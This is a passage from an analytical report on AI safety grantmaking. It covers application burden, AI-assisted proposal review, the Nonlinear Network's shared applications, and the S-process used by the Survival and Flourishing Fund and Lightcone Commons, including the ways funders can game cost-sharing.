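The survey relied on volunteers and their memories. Only 285 people gave the proposal numbers that Herbert and colleagues needed to check outcomes, though their success rate matched the national one. AI safety application forms are far shorter, but the grants are also smaller. In the invented example from earlier, an application takes two days and costs $800. If one in five succeeds, applicants together spend $4,000 for every $30,000 grant. That is 13% of the grant, almost the same proportion as in Australia.

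A shorter form did not save applicants time when the Australian council tried one. In 2014 the council cut the number of online fields from 180 to 68, and applications shrank from about 100 pages to 50. Barnett, Graves and colleagues (2015) repeated the survey for *The impact of a streamlined funding application process on application time* and found that the average time per application had risen from 34 working days to 38.

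They offer several explanations. Researchers may set aside as much time as a grant seems worth, however long the form is. Competition had been getting tougher, and the council had made other changes to the format that created extra work. The people they surveyed had also submitted more applications each, 3.1 compared with 2.2 two years earlier, but that increase is probably misleading because the total number of applications rose by only 2% and neither survey used a random sample. Applicants did spend half as long logged in to the online system, and 75% preferred the new process. Some said they had more time for the science.

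So an AI safety funder that shortens its own form may get better answers without saving applicants much time. A shared form is more likely to save time. Where funders want much more than the shared form contains, a short first stage would help too. Herbert and colleagues recommend such a stage for Australia, with only shortlisted applicants writing a full proposal.

### Too much to read

Applicants can now use AI to write a proposal in minutes. The Robertson Trust, a Scottish charitable foundation, paused its large grants in May 2026 and explained why in *Relaunching our Large Grants* (2026). Demand had been rising for some time and was straining its budget and staff. The trust was also seeing more AI-generated applications, lower overall quality and a falling success rate, and it needed to clear a backlog.

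The trust gave no figures and didn't explain how it recognised AI-written applications. With a limited budget, more applications would have lowered the success rate even if their quality had stayed the same. Existing grantees eligible to reapply could still do so during the pause, so it shut out newcomers. The trust planned to relaunch on 14 September with a short first stage, which requires less work from applicants and lets staff reject unsuitable ones early. A small AI safety fund with one employee could have to pause applications much sooner, and a shared form would make it easier for applicants to send the same AI-written proposal to every funder at once.

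Funders can also use AI. MIT Solve, which supports social ventures, tested a reviewing system based on the language model GPT-4. *The Future of Grant-Making*, by Wagh and Hanna, reports that the system was most reliable at checking basic requirements, such as whether a proposal fitted the funder's priorities. Inexperienced reviewers became more consistent with its help, while experienced ones consulted it selectively. It did not make individual reviews much faster. The paper gives no sample size or effect sizes, and more consistent reviewers aren't necessarily more accurate, since people who follow the same advice will make the same mistakes. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so the finding about speed may no longer hold.

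Stanford Impact Labs, which funds research on social problems, tried a more ambitious system on its own applications. AI agents researched each proposal, then ranked the proposals through more than a thousand pairwise comparisons. In a test on over 200 past applications, the system was about as good as the general reviewers at picking the proposals that eventually won funding. Ranking a year's applications took two days and cost roughly $200, compared with about $3,000 for the usual process.

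The test was in one way unfair to the AI. General reviewers had drawn up the shortlists, so proposals they rejected had little chance of being funded, and their choices were bound to match the final decisions fairly well. The test also can't show whether either ranking picked the projects that did the most good. An AI safety funder with a few hundred old applications could run the same test cheaply, but it would have the same problem because the funder would be comparing the AI's choices with its own past decisions. In a more useful version, the AI would pick out some rejected proposals, and grantmakers who didn't know the original decisions would review them again. Stanford Impact Labs still has people review every proposal.

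## One application sent to many donors: the Nonlinear Network

The Nonlinear Network opened in April 2023 and let AI safety projects send one application to dozens of donors. It grew out of a fund that Nonlinear set up in a hurry after FTX collapsed.

### An emergency fund

On 13 November 2022, days after FTX collapsed, *Announcing Nonlinear Emergency Funding* (Woods, Spartz and Spartz, 2022) offered help to people who had been counting on grants from the FTX Future Fund. Applicants could ask for less than $10,000 through a form that took under ten minutes. The money was meant to keep them going until larger funders could step in. Anyone with a Future Fund grant could apply, whether or not they worked on AI safety. Nonlinear first funded the program from its own operating budget and asked other donors to contribute.

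The blogger Scott Alexander was looking for donors at the same time. In *Open Thread 250*, he told his readers that the past year had been a terrible time to be a donor because FTX had funded good projects before anyone else could find them, but that many excellent charities now needed only a little money to survive. He didn't expect to fill more than a few percent of the funding gap, but he put Nonlinear in touch with a few dozen people who wanted to help.

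If applicants agreed, Nonlinear put their applications in an online table that about 30 donors could read. The donors shared a group chat and checked applicants together. Some, including Alexander, looked at Nonlinear's recommendations and then let it decide for them, while others made their own choices. In total, the donors gave roughly $500,000, which Nonlinear said was far more than it had expected.

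An intermediary could also get advice once for everyone, including donors giving $5,000, who would be unlikely to hire a lawyer themselves. One commenter worried that FTX's creditors might reclaim money from grantees, and that a donor's gift could end up with them. Drew Spartz of Nonlinear replied that he and his colleagues had spoken to lawyers and to investors who specialise in distressed debt, and were less concerned than some people, especially about very small grants.

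About 40 people had applied by 4 December, according to a rough count by an intern at Nonlinear. To the intern's knowledge, Nonlinear had approved about ten of the most urgent requests. Around eight applicants needed an answer within a week, and one needed it in less than three days.

It would take more than 50 grants of less than $10,000 each to reach $500,000, but only 40 people had applied. Either many more people applied after 4 December, or donors gave some applicants more than the advertised limit. Nonlinear doesn't seem to have published a list of the grants, so it's hard to tell which.

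Conditions were also unusually good for sharing applications, and none of them would hold in an ordinary open call. The donors had money ready and had struggled to find projects, and in early December there were only one or two applications for each donor. The applicants had lost their funding because FTX failed, not because a funder had reviewed their work and rejected it. Many had already passed the Future Fund's selection, so donors had less reason than usual to worry about adverse selection.

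### Four times the recipients, ten times the money

When Nonlinear launched the Network, it wrote that its biggest lesson from the emergency fund was to share applications. It said that sharing them had possibly quadrupled the number of people who got funding and increased donations tenfold.

Nonlinear said only "possibly", and gave no data or calculation. It compared what happened with its own guess about what would have happened otherwise, in a post that asked people to join a bigger version of the scheme. The claim implies that about $50,000 would have gone out without sharing, which is plausible for a small organisation paying for grants from its own budget. If the ten approvals in early December were all that Nonlinear could have managed alone, four times as many would be 40, the total number of people who had applied by then.

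Even if both multiples are right, they may not measure the effect of sharing applications. Alexander's appeal brought in donors, and the table let them see applications. Those donors could have given without the table by trusting Nonlinear to choose, as Alexander did. Suppose Nonlinear had $50,000 of its own, donors who delegated their decisions gave $150,000, and donors who used the table gave $300,000 (these figures are invented). The total, $500,000, would be ten times what Nonlinear had alone. But Nonlinear would have had $200,000 without the table, so the table would have multiplied the total by only two and a half.

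The donors might also have given this money to other projects anyway. When a commenter raised a different worry about the Network, Nonlinear replied that "all these donors were giving anyways" and that it was just offering them better options. This referred to the 2023 donors, but many of the 2022 donors were probably in the same position. If so, the emergency fund directed money to these applicants without adding much to the donors' total giving. That could still be very valuable if the donors would otherwise have picked worse projects, but it would not mean that total donations had increased tenfold.

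Some recipients might also have found the money elsewhere. Open Philanthropy was taking applications from people who had lost FTX grants, and when Nonlinear closed its fund, it directed people to Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Someone who would have got a grant from Open Philanthropy in February got money two months sooner from the emergency fund. That matters a great deal to a person who can't pay the rent in December, but that person shouldn't be counted as a new recipient.

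Nonlinear could have tested the claim with fairly simple records. For each applicant, it would have needed the amount requested, the amount each donor gave, and any other funding the applicant found over the next six months. Before showing donors the table, it could have asked how much they planned to give that winter and to whom. Applicants who refused to let Nonlinear share their applications would have made a rough comparison group, although they may have had more sensitive work or better prospects elsewhere.

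A later round could have gone further by showing a random selection of applications to only ten donors and the rest to every donor. If the widely shared applications raised no more money than the others, reaching more donors would not help an applicant much. Even if they did raise more, total giving might not have risen, because donors might have given them money that would otherwise have gone to the other applications. To find out, Nonlinear would still have needed to ask donors about their giving plans.

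### Opening the table to new projects

Nonlinear invited anyone with an AI safety project to apply to many funders at once in *Apply to >30 AI safety funders in one application* (2023). A second copy of the announcement gave the number of funders as about 50. Projects could be technical or non-technical, and applicants could ask for anything from a few thousand dollars to a few million. People could also apply for money to learn new skills.

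Our researcher with the $30,000 plan would have pasted in an application already written for another fund, even if that fund had not yet answered. Nonlinear moved the deadline from 17 May to 24 May to avoid a clash with a major machine learning conference. Donors also had to apply to join. Nonlinear would then give each donor access to applications that matched their interests, such as interpretability, forecasting or unusually ambitious projects. A donor who liked an application could write to the applicant directly or ask Nonlinear to help coordinate.

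Donors who weren't interested didn't have to do anything. Nonlinear presented this as an advantage for both sides, since donors would not have to reject people or fend off sales pitches, and applicants would not have to ask dozens of people and hear "no" from most of them. It probably made donors more willing to join, but silence is hard for an applicant to interpret. If our researcher had heard nothing by July, perhaps nobody had opened the application, ten donors had read it and disliked it, or two donors had liked it and each assumed the other would pay. The best next step is different in each case. Nonlinear could have told applicants how many donors had opened their application without naming the donors.

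One applicant, the Stanford master's student who had found it unclear who all the funders were, gave his reasons for applying in an interview, and Manifold Markets put the notes online. The application looked simple, and its deadline came just as he was starting to need money. He also wanted to reach a more varied set of donors than the few large funders with strong views about what to support. He had already recommended the Network to other people and thought he should try it himself.

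He spent about 20 hours planning the project and less than an hour on the budget. He couldn't save time by pasting in an old application, because this was his first attempt to get money for research. The notes also mention other possible funders, including an OpenAI grant programme, so a grant through the Network may have mattered less. They include a heading for a draft grant rationale, so somebody was apparently considering funding him, but it isn't clear whether a grant followed.

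### What became of the 2023 round

Foresight Institute's *Nonlinear Network Information Session* summarises a talk in which Nonlinear's Kat Woods covered a "successful first funding round" and plans for later ones, but it gives no figures. Foresight, a nonprofit that supports work on new technologies, calls the Network its own initiative, while Nonlinear's announcements describe it as Nonlinear's experiment.

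Nonlinear appears not to have published the number of applications or grants in the round, the total given, or how many of the 50 or so funders gave anything. Somebody asked under the announcement on the forum LessWrong whether the Network would run again. As of September 2026 nobody had replied, and there is no sign that a second round took place.

Without these numbers, "successful" could describe very different results. Suppose 200 people applied and ten of the 50 funders gave $20,000 each. The $200,000 would fund six or seven projects the size of our researcher's, and those applicants would have good reason to call the round a success, but the other 193 or so would have received nothing. Half a million dollars from two donors who already knew the applicants would look better in a summary but would be weaker evidence that the method works.

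The plans for later rounds included matching donations and a method called quadratic funding. In quadratic funding, a central pot tops up donations, and projects with many donors get the biggest top-ups. The organiser adds up the square roots of all the donations to a project and squares the result to get the project's total. If 25 people give $100 each, the square roots add up to 250, so the total is $62,500, and the pot pays the $60,000 that the donors didn't. If a single person gives $2,500, the total is just $2,500 and the pot pays nothing. (When the pot is too small, the organiser scales every top-up down.)

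Quadratic funding would have changed the Network considerably, but Nonlinear doesn't seem to have tried it. In the original version, a project needed only one enthusiastic donor. Quadratic funding favours projects that many donors like, which gives some protection against one person's bad judgement but does little for an unusual project with a single backer. Donors can also exploit it by splitting a gift among friends.

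Catalyze Impact, which supports new AI safety organisations, later tried a narrower version of the Network. In late 2024 it was inviting people to join two networks, one for donors with at least $15,000 to give to nonprofits and one for investors with at least $20,000. The next round, planned for early February 2025, was to focus on new technical organisations. These limits would have left each donor fewer proposals to read, but they would also have shut out our researcher, who isn't starting an organisation, and many earn-to-givers with less to give.

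### Time, waiting and harmful projects

One commenter asked whether sending applications to so many funders would use up more of grantmakers' already scarce time. But the Network could also bring in new readers. Most earn-to-givers don't work as grantmakers, so the time they spend reading proposals doesn't reduce the time large funds have for reviewing them. They may still email an experienced grantmaker to ask whether a project is any good, though, and if 50 donors did this, the emails would soon become a burden.

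The same commenter feared that donors would hold back from a project because they knew many others could see it, and would prefer to fund people who had applied only to them. Nonlinear does not seem to have answered either point. Emergency applicants had some protection against this kind of waiting, because a donor who knows that an applicant needs an urgent answer can't wait long to see who else will fund the project. In 2023 Nonlinear set deadlines for applications and for donors to join, but its announcement gave no deadline for funding decisions.

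Another commenter asked how the Network would stop projects that might do serious harm. The LTFF might spot the danger and refuse to fund such a project, but a less experienced donor might miss it and fund the project anyway, which would be another example of the unilateralist's curse. Nonlinear gave four reasons to worry less about this.

Its first argument was that the donors were giving anyway and would now have more to choose from. This doesn't help much, because the new options might include the project that the LTFF had refused. A donor who would otherwise have given $20,000 to an established charity could now unknowingly give it to a project whose leader had faked data.

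Nonlinear also expected other people to catch bad ideas, reasoning that Effective Altruism Forum users would harshly criticize a funded project with a bad plan. Public criticism may well stop a foolish plan that its founders announce, but it is less likely to stop a private grant that nobody posts about, and it usually comes after the money has gone out. Forum readers also wouldn't know about confidential complaints against an applicant, which led the LTFF to reject some applications.

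The third reply was that LTFF managers are fallible and might miss harmful projects too. That is true, but adding more fallible donors doesn't correct the LTFF's mistakes. Finally, Nonlinear said it worried far more about the "bureaucrat's curse". It didn't define the term, but it presumably meant the opposite problem, cautious gatekeepers blocking good projects. This was a reasonable concern for an applicant who knew of only one fund, but Nonlinear gave no figures to show that it was the bigger problem.

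A warning system would have dealt with some of this. The Network could have asked a few experienced grantmakers to look through the list and mark any project they had specific concerns about, so that an interested donor knew to contact them before donating. This would have taken much less time than a full assessment and left the decision with the donor. It would also have given those grantmakers some power over applicants who might never learn that they had been marked.

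### Trusting the operator

Nonlinear decided which donors could join and which applications matched their interests, though it stressed that it was not making funding decisions and was only helping people find each other. Suppose 20 donors ask for projects on testing AI models and five ask for interpretability. Our researcher's work on detecting deception could fit either label, so the label chosen would determine whether five or 20 donors saw it. An operator could choose carelessly or favour friends, and applicants would have no way of finding out.

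The operator may also want money from the same donors. Nonlinear had received nearly $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $250,000 from the Future Fund by December 2023, according to the EA Forum's *Nonlinear* page. There is no evidence that it used the Network to raise money for itself, but a list of 50 people who want to fund AI safety is valuable to any organisation that depends on donations. An operator could reassure applicants by promising not to ask those donors for money itself.

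Some people also distrusted Nonlinear itself. An anonymous commenter on the emergency fund's announcement accused Nonlinear of mistreating staff and interns, but acknowledged that the information was secondhand and without hard evidence. Woods denied the accusation. She said that many people had heard the story indirectly from one former employee, and she offered to show bank records and recorded interviews to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which has a team that handles such complaints. Two people who were interns at the time described good experiences.

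The dispute about Nonlinear came up again in discussion of the Network. One LessWrong commenter liked the idea but did not trust Nonlinear to run it, citing poor reviews of a company that one of Nonlinear's leaders used to run. Nonlinear replied that the worst ratings dated from after he had left, and that moderators had banned two users for creating about eight fake accounts in the earlier discussion. The commenter corrected the original post and said the criticism was now weaker but still applied.

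An intermediary can lose users over a dispute like this whether or not the accusations are true, since few applicants have time to investigate. The Network's design limited how much anyone had to trust Nonlinear. Donors could contact applicants directly, so the money didn't have to pass through Nonlinear's accounts, and donors could ignore its opinion of a project. Applicants took more risk, because they were sending their plans to dozens of people Nonlinear had admitted, whose names they might not know.

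Another LessWrong commenter wanted to apply but worried about being associated with an organisation whose reputation was in question. They asked for an open-source tool that gave the operator no way to interfere with who applied to whom. Nonlinear does not seem to have replied to this suggestion. A simpler version would let every approved donor see every application and use the labels only as search filters. It would also send each applicant a list of the donors who had access. Donors who want to stay anonymous might refuse to be listed, but the operator could at least publish how many there were and how it had chosen them.

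## Funders splitting the bill: the S-process and Lightcone Commons

Nonlinear showed one application to many donors but left each donor to decide alone, so two donors who liked the same project could each wait for the other to pay. The S-process avoids some of this waiting by working out what each donor would pay before anyone commits money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has used it for years to give away Jaan Tallinn's money. In July 2026 Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, launched Lightcone Commons, a version for other donors.

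### From rankings to grants

Evaluators, whom SFF calls recommenders, read the applications. For each project, they then tell the software how valuable the next dollar would be at each level of funding. This marginal value function usually falls as a project gets more money, because the most important expenses come first.

Suppose an evaluator values the first dollar for an interpretability project at 10 and each additional dollar at steadily less, reaching zero at $100,000. For a policy project, the value starts at 6 and falls steadily to zero at $120,000. The software gives the first $40,000 to interpretability, because each of those dollars is worth more there than the first dollar would be in policy. It then divides the rest so that the next dollar is equally valuable in both projects. With a budget of $100,000, interpretability gets $60,000 and policy gets $40,000. The evaluator never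 has to name a grant size, and the software can recalculate at once if the budget changes.

Funders can rank projects in the same way, or they can rank the evaluators. A funder might follow one evaluator's choices for the first $200,000, then divide the rest between that evaluator and a second one. The "S" stands for "simulation" because everyone can try out many ways of delegating and see which grants would result (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). A funder considering a second $1 million can see which grants it would pay for.

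Funders decide how much to give after they can read the evaluators' reasoning. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, told Chen that a funder who had expected to give $2 million could then give $200,000, or nothing. This requires less trust than giving a fortune to a foundation. Evaluators also have to compete for the funder's money, which gives them a reason to explain their choices and point out each other's mistakes.

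A funder doesn't have to choose between individual evaluators. Habryka said an AI system has also ranked the applications in every round, and a "mean recommender" averages everyone's valuations. The results table in *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* has a separate column for the mean. Following the average protects a funder from one evaluator's bad judgement, but gives less money to an unusual project that only one evaluator likes.

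### Splitting the cost of one project

Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026), which announced the new platform, describes a rule for sharing costs. Funders who want to support the same project split its cost in proportion to the total each is giving away. If one funder wants the project to get more money than the others do, that funder pays the extra alone.

Suppose funder A has $300,000 and wants project X to receive up to $100,000. Funder B has $100,000 and wants it to receive up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 three to one, so A pays $75,000 and B pays $25,000. B then pays the next $50,000 alone. X gets $150,000, and each funder has paid $75,000 even though A has three times as much money.

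If B withdraws before the round closes, A pays the full $100,000 and X gets $50,000 less. So when B takes part, only $50,000 of B's $75,000 increases what X gets. The other $25,000 replaces money A would have given X, which A can then spend on projects that B may not care about. This gives B a reason to cheat, and A has a similar one.

| What the funders do | A pays for X | B pays for X | X receives |
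|---|---|---|---|
| Both rank X honestly | $75,000 | $75,000 | $150,000 |
| B withdraws | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| A pretends not to want X | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| A brings only $100,000 to the round | $50,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| B leaves X out, then gives to it privately | $100,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 |

A's simplest trick is to leave X out of its ranking. B then spends its whole budget on X, so X gets the $100,000 that A wanted it to have, and A keeps all $300,000 for other projects. A could also bring only $100,000 to the round and give away the other $200,000 privately. The two budgets would then look equal, so A would pay half of the first $100,000 instead of three-quarters. B could let A pay $100,000, then give X another $50,000 itself after the round. If both funders leave X out because each expects the other to pay, X gets nothing.

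Lightcone Commons makes these tricks harder by letting everyone respond. When a funder changes a budget or a ranking, the others can change theirs too, and the round closes only when everyone approves the result. If B sees that A has dropped X, B can offer less. Habryka says that if the changes keep cycling without settling, he will arrange a compromise or remove a funder. Once the round closes, funders have two months to pay, and anyone who doesn't can never take part again.

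The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has been an SFF evaluator four times and joined the new platform's first round. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, he argues that people can game the system a little but can't do it without being obvious. This seems right about evaluators who praise a project in writing and then rank it low because they expect someone else to fund it, which is the kind of gaming that Habryka wants funders to look for. The argument is less convincing about funders, who don't have to explain themselves. Nobody can prove that A secretly likes X, or see the $200,000 that A kept out of the round.

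The rule also can't divide costs with funders who haven't joined. Zach, an evaluator in SFF's 2026 round, complained in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026) that evaluators thought too little about what Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, would do. If Good Ventures would have paid X's whole $150,000 anyway, A and B's grants would save Good Ventures $150,000 and leave X no better off. Good Ventures could then fund something else, but A and B would have no say in what. According to Zach, Good Ventures is often glad when more flexible donors move from groups it fully funds to good projects it can't fund.

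### SFF, speculation grants and Lightspeed

SFF has helped Tallinn direct about $150 million to more than 300 projects, according to Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list*. That averages about half a million dollars per project. In the second half of 2023, SFF had six evaluators and two funders: Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit he helped found. Since 2024, SFF has also run two smaller tracks, on freedom and fairness, with three evaluators each. In 2026 it added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, so some of its money goes to work outside AI safety.

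Having several independent evaluators doesn't guarantee variety, because evaluators who know the same people may find the same projects. In *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)*, which discusses his first round in 2021, Zvi noted that most of the money had gone to organisations that openly identified with effective altruism, the charitable movement that many early AI safety donors belonged to.

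An SFF round takes six to eight months, which is too long for many projects, so SFF also makes *speculation grants*. Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses individuals, some of them anonymous, and gives each a budget. Any one of them can approve a grant without waiting for the main round, and most organisations get the money within a month of approval. Evaluators in the main round later assess these grants, so the people who made them find out whether others agree.

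The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $0.59 million of speculation grants in excess of what the round later recommended for the same organisations, which is under 2% of the $35 million SFF gave in 2025. This suggests that the early grants rarely went far beyond what the evaluators wanted, although a speculation grant much smaller than the final recommendation could not have exceeded it.

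A speculation grant is also the usual way into the main round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says that more than 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received one. Evaluators can let in an application without one, but rarely do. So one person with a speculation budget can give a project both quick money and a place in the round, and a project that none of these people choose will probably get neither. This filter saves the evaluators time, but it also means that the projects they carefully compare are mostly ones that a small group chose more quickly at the start.

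Our researcher with the $30,000 plan would also need a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives the grant on that person's behalf, because SFF can't recommend money for an individual without one. In 2023, Habryka's team tried to make funding easier to get for such applicants with a separate round. *Launching Lightspeed Grants* describes a plan for about five evaluators, with Tallinn again as the main funder. Individuals and projects without a charity could apply, and Hack Club Bank would sponsor successful applicants who needed it.

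Lightspeed used the same basic procedure for a wider group of applicants, but most of its money came from the same donor. Habryka later told Chen that Lightspeed's publicity had focused on giving applicants a good experience, whereas his new platform first had to persuade funders. His hardest problem was explaining the S-process to them, and even Chen admitted that he still didn't quite understand it.

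### Two hundred applications and thirty hours

In 2026 SFF asked each evaluator for about 30 hours. That year's main round had about 200 applications, which left about nine minutes for each, before subtracting time for meetings. The previous year's round had 120 applications, so if evaluators spent the same total time in both years, each application got 40% less of it in 2026. Zach recalled that SFF allowed one hour for looking at the top of each of 150 to 200 applications and scoring it from 0 to 4, or around 20 seconds per application.

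Zach spent far more than 30 hours and said he probably didn't read a single application in full. The applications were so long that evaluators often read AI summaries instead. Zvi has also spent more than 30 hours every time, sometimes several times that, even though he already knew many of the applicants. He wrote that nobody can keep track of more than 200 applications at once and that the process was clearly breaking down. Both complained about having to go through every application, including many that didn't interest them.

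Evaluators work long hours partly because of the S-process itself. Funders decide at the end how much money to put behind each evaluator, and Zach noticed that an evaluator who writes more and argues better may therefore control a larger budget. Zvi pointed out that evaluators may be allocating as much money as they will earn in their lives, which makes it hard to stop after 30 hours.

The marginal value functions also caused problems. One experienced evaluator's curves implied that no applicant could do any good with funding beyond $1.7 million. After Zach objected, the evaluator raised the limit for some applicants. Another participant, who thought the criticism might be about them, replied that the figure had made more sense in context but endorsed the rest of Zach's post. Someone happened to catch this problem, but a less obvious mistake in a curve could change grant amounts without anyone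 noticing.

SFF also lets applicants ask for matching pledges. With a two-to-one pledge, if an outside donor gives $10,000, an SFF funder adds $20,000, up to a limit. The pledges are meant to bring in other donors and make grantees less dependent on SFF. But Zach thought most evaluators didn't understand how the software handled the pledges, and that several had probably left the settings at their defaults. If so, some projects received pledges that didn't reflect anyone's opinion.

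Ethan, who runs the company that operates SFF, answered many of Zach's criticisms in the comments on *SFF is very suboptimal*. Evaluators had to skim all 200 proposals but form opinions on only 50, and the software let them divide up the closer reading. A bug that stopped them from finishing the skim affected three proposals, and the team fixed it within a day. Zach had said the software regularly deleted his work. Ethan's team checked the edit log and found that the software had reverted one of Zach's notes and cut three short.

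He also disputed the complaint about the form, which Habryka had made too. He wrote that the request for a speculation grant is part of the main application, and that applicants can leave blank the question about why they need money quickly. Applicants therefore don't have to invent an emergency, but some evidently believed they did, and Ethan accepted that the experience of applying needed work. Another commenter, used to applications of over 100 pages for American medical research grants, found SFF's form much easier but full of nearly identical questions.

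Ethan defended the long form mainly on the grounds that a shorter one would attract more low-effort applications, which would compete with careful ones for attention. In Arnosti and colleagues' model, such a barrier helps only the people who screen applications. SFF's long form hadn't stopped the number of applications to evaluate from rising by two-thirds. Limiting how many each evaluator must look at would address the workload more directly.

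The corrections make SFF look less careless than Zach's account did, but they don't solve the workload problem. Even if evaluators spent 29 of their 30 hours on the 50 proposals, they would have about 35 minutes for each. Three evaluators from the round have publicly backed the criticisms, although Zvi still views SFF positively overall. Zach thought that SFF did much more good than harm, and that its grants probably achieved more than half of what a better system could achieve with the same budget, but he didn't explain how he reached that estimate.

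SFF's rules about what it would fund caused a separate dispute. Habryka told Chen SFF had suddenly stopped all speculation grants to advocacy organisations, which affected about 25 groups that had expected money. He guessed this delayed between $3 million and $10 million in funding. He also described a rule permanently excluding anyone who seemed to advocate violence, even in a joke told by a fictional character. Zach found the advocacy policies confusing. Another evaluator said SFF had asked them to wait for its final policy in September before writing about their biggest concern.

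Habryka was about to launch a competitor, and nobody from SFF gave its side of the advocacy dispute in the same conversation. Ethan reported that speculators had approved over $8 million in April and May, so early grants had not stopped altogether. Still, the dispute shows that the people who run an S-process can influence the grants without ranking any projects. Chen had thought the evaluators and speculators were in charge, and was surprised by how much the organisers could decide.

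### What Lightcone Commons changed

Lightcone Commons keeps SFF's basic procedure but drops several of its requirements. Evaluators can ignore applications outside their field, and they don't have to attend meetings. Applicants don't need a speculation grant to get in. Evaluators weigh matching pledges like any other information. Habryka first described SFF's rules as stricter than they were, and changed his announcement after someone from SFF corrected him in the comments.

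Applicants describe their work, what they would do with the money, and who is involved, and they give some practical details. Individuals can apply, and the platform provides a fiscal sponsor if their work counts as charitable. Applicants can keep editing their answers after submitting them, so a researcher whose plans change doesn't have to start again. Our researcher could probably paste in most of an existing proposal.

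Some people didn't have to do that. Habryka's team imported recent applications from the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and grantmaking.ai, and emailed applicants about how to edit them. An application from someone who had known only of the Long-Term Future Fund, which was about to close, could now reach several more funders. This is the clearest example so far of established AI safety funders sharing a pool of applications. Sharing applications helps most if those funders have spare money and time.

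Habryka warned that the platform probably couldn't pay people in Russia or India. One Indian researcher suggested treating the money as payment for research services, which could avoid India's rules on foreign donations, and Habryka said he would look into it. In mid-November 2026, Lightcone Commons' *Apply* still included the same warning.

The service is aimed at donors who give at least $100,000 a year. They must also think they are reasonably likely to give $50,000 or more in the coming round, and have a call with Habryka first. An earn-to-giver with $20,000 therefore has too little to take part. For the earlier example of a donor with $500,000, the platform charges 3%, and evaluators get 2% of any money she gives on their recommendation. If she relied on evaluators for all of it, she would pay $25,000 in fees on top of her grants. Larger donors pay a lower rate.

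In return, she could save a lot of time. Habryka estimates that a funder would need 2 or 3 hours if she brings a trusted evaluator, about 10 if she needs to choose among strangers, and about 50 if she wants to pick projects herself. The 10-hour estimate may be optimistic, because a funder can learn in that time which evaluators argue well but may not learn whose past recommendations succeeded.

Evaluators can expect to spend 40 to 50 hours preparing, plus 20 to 30 hours on each round. An evaluator who directs $2 million receives $40,000, while one who directs $100,000 receives $2,000 for the same work. The fee rewards evaluators for winning funders' trust, and it may attract experts who wouldn't work for free. But it doesn't depend on whether the projects turn out well, so a persuasive evaluator with poor judgement can earn as much as a good one. Funders can correct this only if they later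 check how the projects turned out.

Evaluators can choose what to read, so if the platform attracts the thousands of applications Habryka hopes for, many may never get a careful reading. Lightcone's staff look at each application first, give it up to five stars, and add subject tags and a score from Pangram, a tool that detects AI-written text. Busy evaluators will naturally start with the highest-rated applications. One commenter asked whether the staff's views about impact would therefore steer the money. This could happen without anyone intending it, and the platform could test for it by hiding the ratings for a random sample of applications.

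A commenter also worried about speed, calculating that applicants might wait two to five months for a decision, because the first round closed on 23 August, two months before its results were due, and later rounds would come every three months. Someone on Lightcone's side replied that the early closing date applied only to the first round. After that, the average wait should fall to about two months, and to two or three weeks if the platform later moves to monthly rounds. For comparison, applicants to SFF's main round in 2026 waited more than five months after the deadline.

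As at SFF, individuals with budgets can make early grants. Suppose one of them gives our researcher $10,000 in September, and the next round allocates $30,000 to the project. The first $10,000 of that goes back into the early funder's budget, and the researcher gets the other $20,000. If the round allocates nothing, the researcher keeps the $10,000 and the early funder has less to give next time, though a funder can choose to refund part of it if the project nearly succeeded. Habryka wants most successful applicants to get some money within a week or two, but expected few early grants in the first round.

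No funder or evaluator can veto another's grant. This helps unusual projects get funded, but the most optimistic funder could also pay for something harmful. Lightcone Commons lets evaluators comment on each other's reasoning, so a funder is more likely to hear a warning than a Nonlinear donor was. Evaluators can restrict who reads a sensitive assessment, and Habryka expects more of them to do so if the number of funders grows. Warnings would then be less likely to reach the people who need them.

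Habryka has a lot of influence over a platform that he wants to be neutral. He interviews new funders and personally chooses every evaluator that a funder doesn't bring in. He is an evaluator himself, and his company can refuse to handle a payment, although the funder may then send the money directly. Other evaluators in the first round include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also raises money from AI safety donors. Funders would do well to check how evaluators ranked their own organisations and those organisations' rivals.

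One reader of Zvi's post asked how Lightcone could look after other people's giving when it had a reputation for often being close to bankruptcy. Earlier in 2026, Habryka had said that Lightcone was finally stable enough to hire. The 3% fee should help, as it would bring in $600,000 on a $20 million round, or less after discounts for large donors. This income gives Lightcone a reason to keep funders happy and the amounts large, and much less reason to tell a donor that nothing in a round is worth funding.

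### How much of the money is new?

By mid-November 2026, Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* had announced that the first round's grants were decided. In July, Habryka had expected the round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* later put the platform's expected giving for 2026 at $45 million, although the second round wasn't due to finish until January 2027. Either the first round grew well beyond what Habryka expected, or the $45 million estimate includes early grants and money for later rounds.

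The list of funders at launch gives some idea of where the money came from. Funders could join or leave until the end, so the list shows intentions rather than final contributions.

| Funder | Expected in the first round |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10 million, if others gave $10 million |
| Dustin Moskovitz | About $5 million |
| First anonymous donor | At least $3 million |
| Second anonymous donor | At least $2 million |
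| Long-Term Future Fund | About $2 million |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | About $2 million |
| Timothy Telleen-Lawton | About $200,000 |
| Andreas Stuhlmüller | About $100,000 |

These add up to $24.3 million. Tallinn, Moskovitz and the two funds, which all already supported AI safety, account for $19 million, or 78%. At most about $5.3 million, or 22%, could have come from donors new to the field. The true figure may well be lower, because some anonymous donors may have funded AI safety before.

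The anonymous donors may still have mattered more than their share suggests. Tallinn's $10 million depended on other funders giving the same amount, and without the two anonymous donors, the others' contributions come to about $9.3 million. If Tallinn had kept strictly to his condition, the anonymous donors' $5 million could have raised the round from $9 million to $24 million. But he might have relaxed the condition or given the $10 million through SFF instead, in which case the field would have gained much less from their money.

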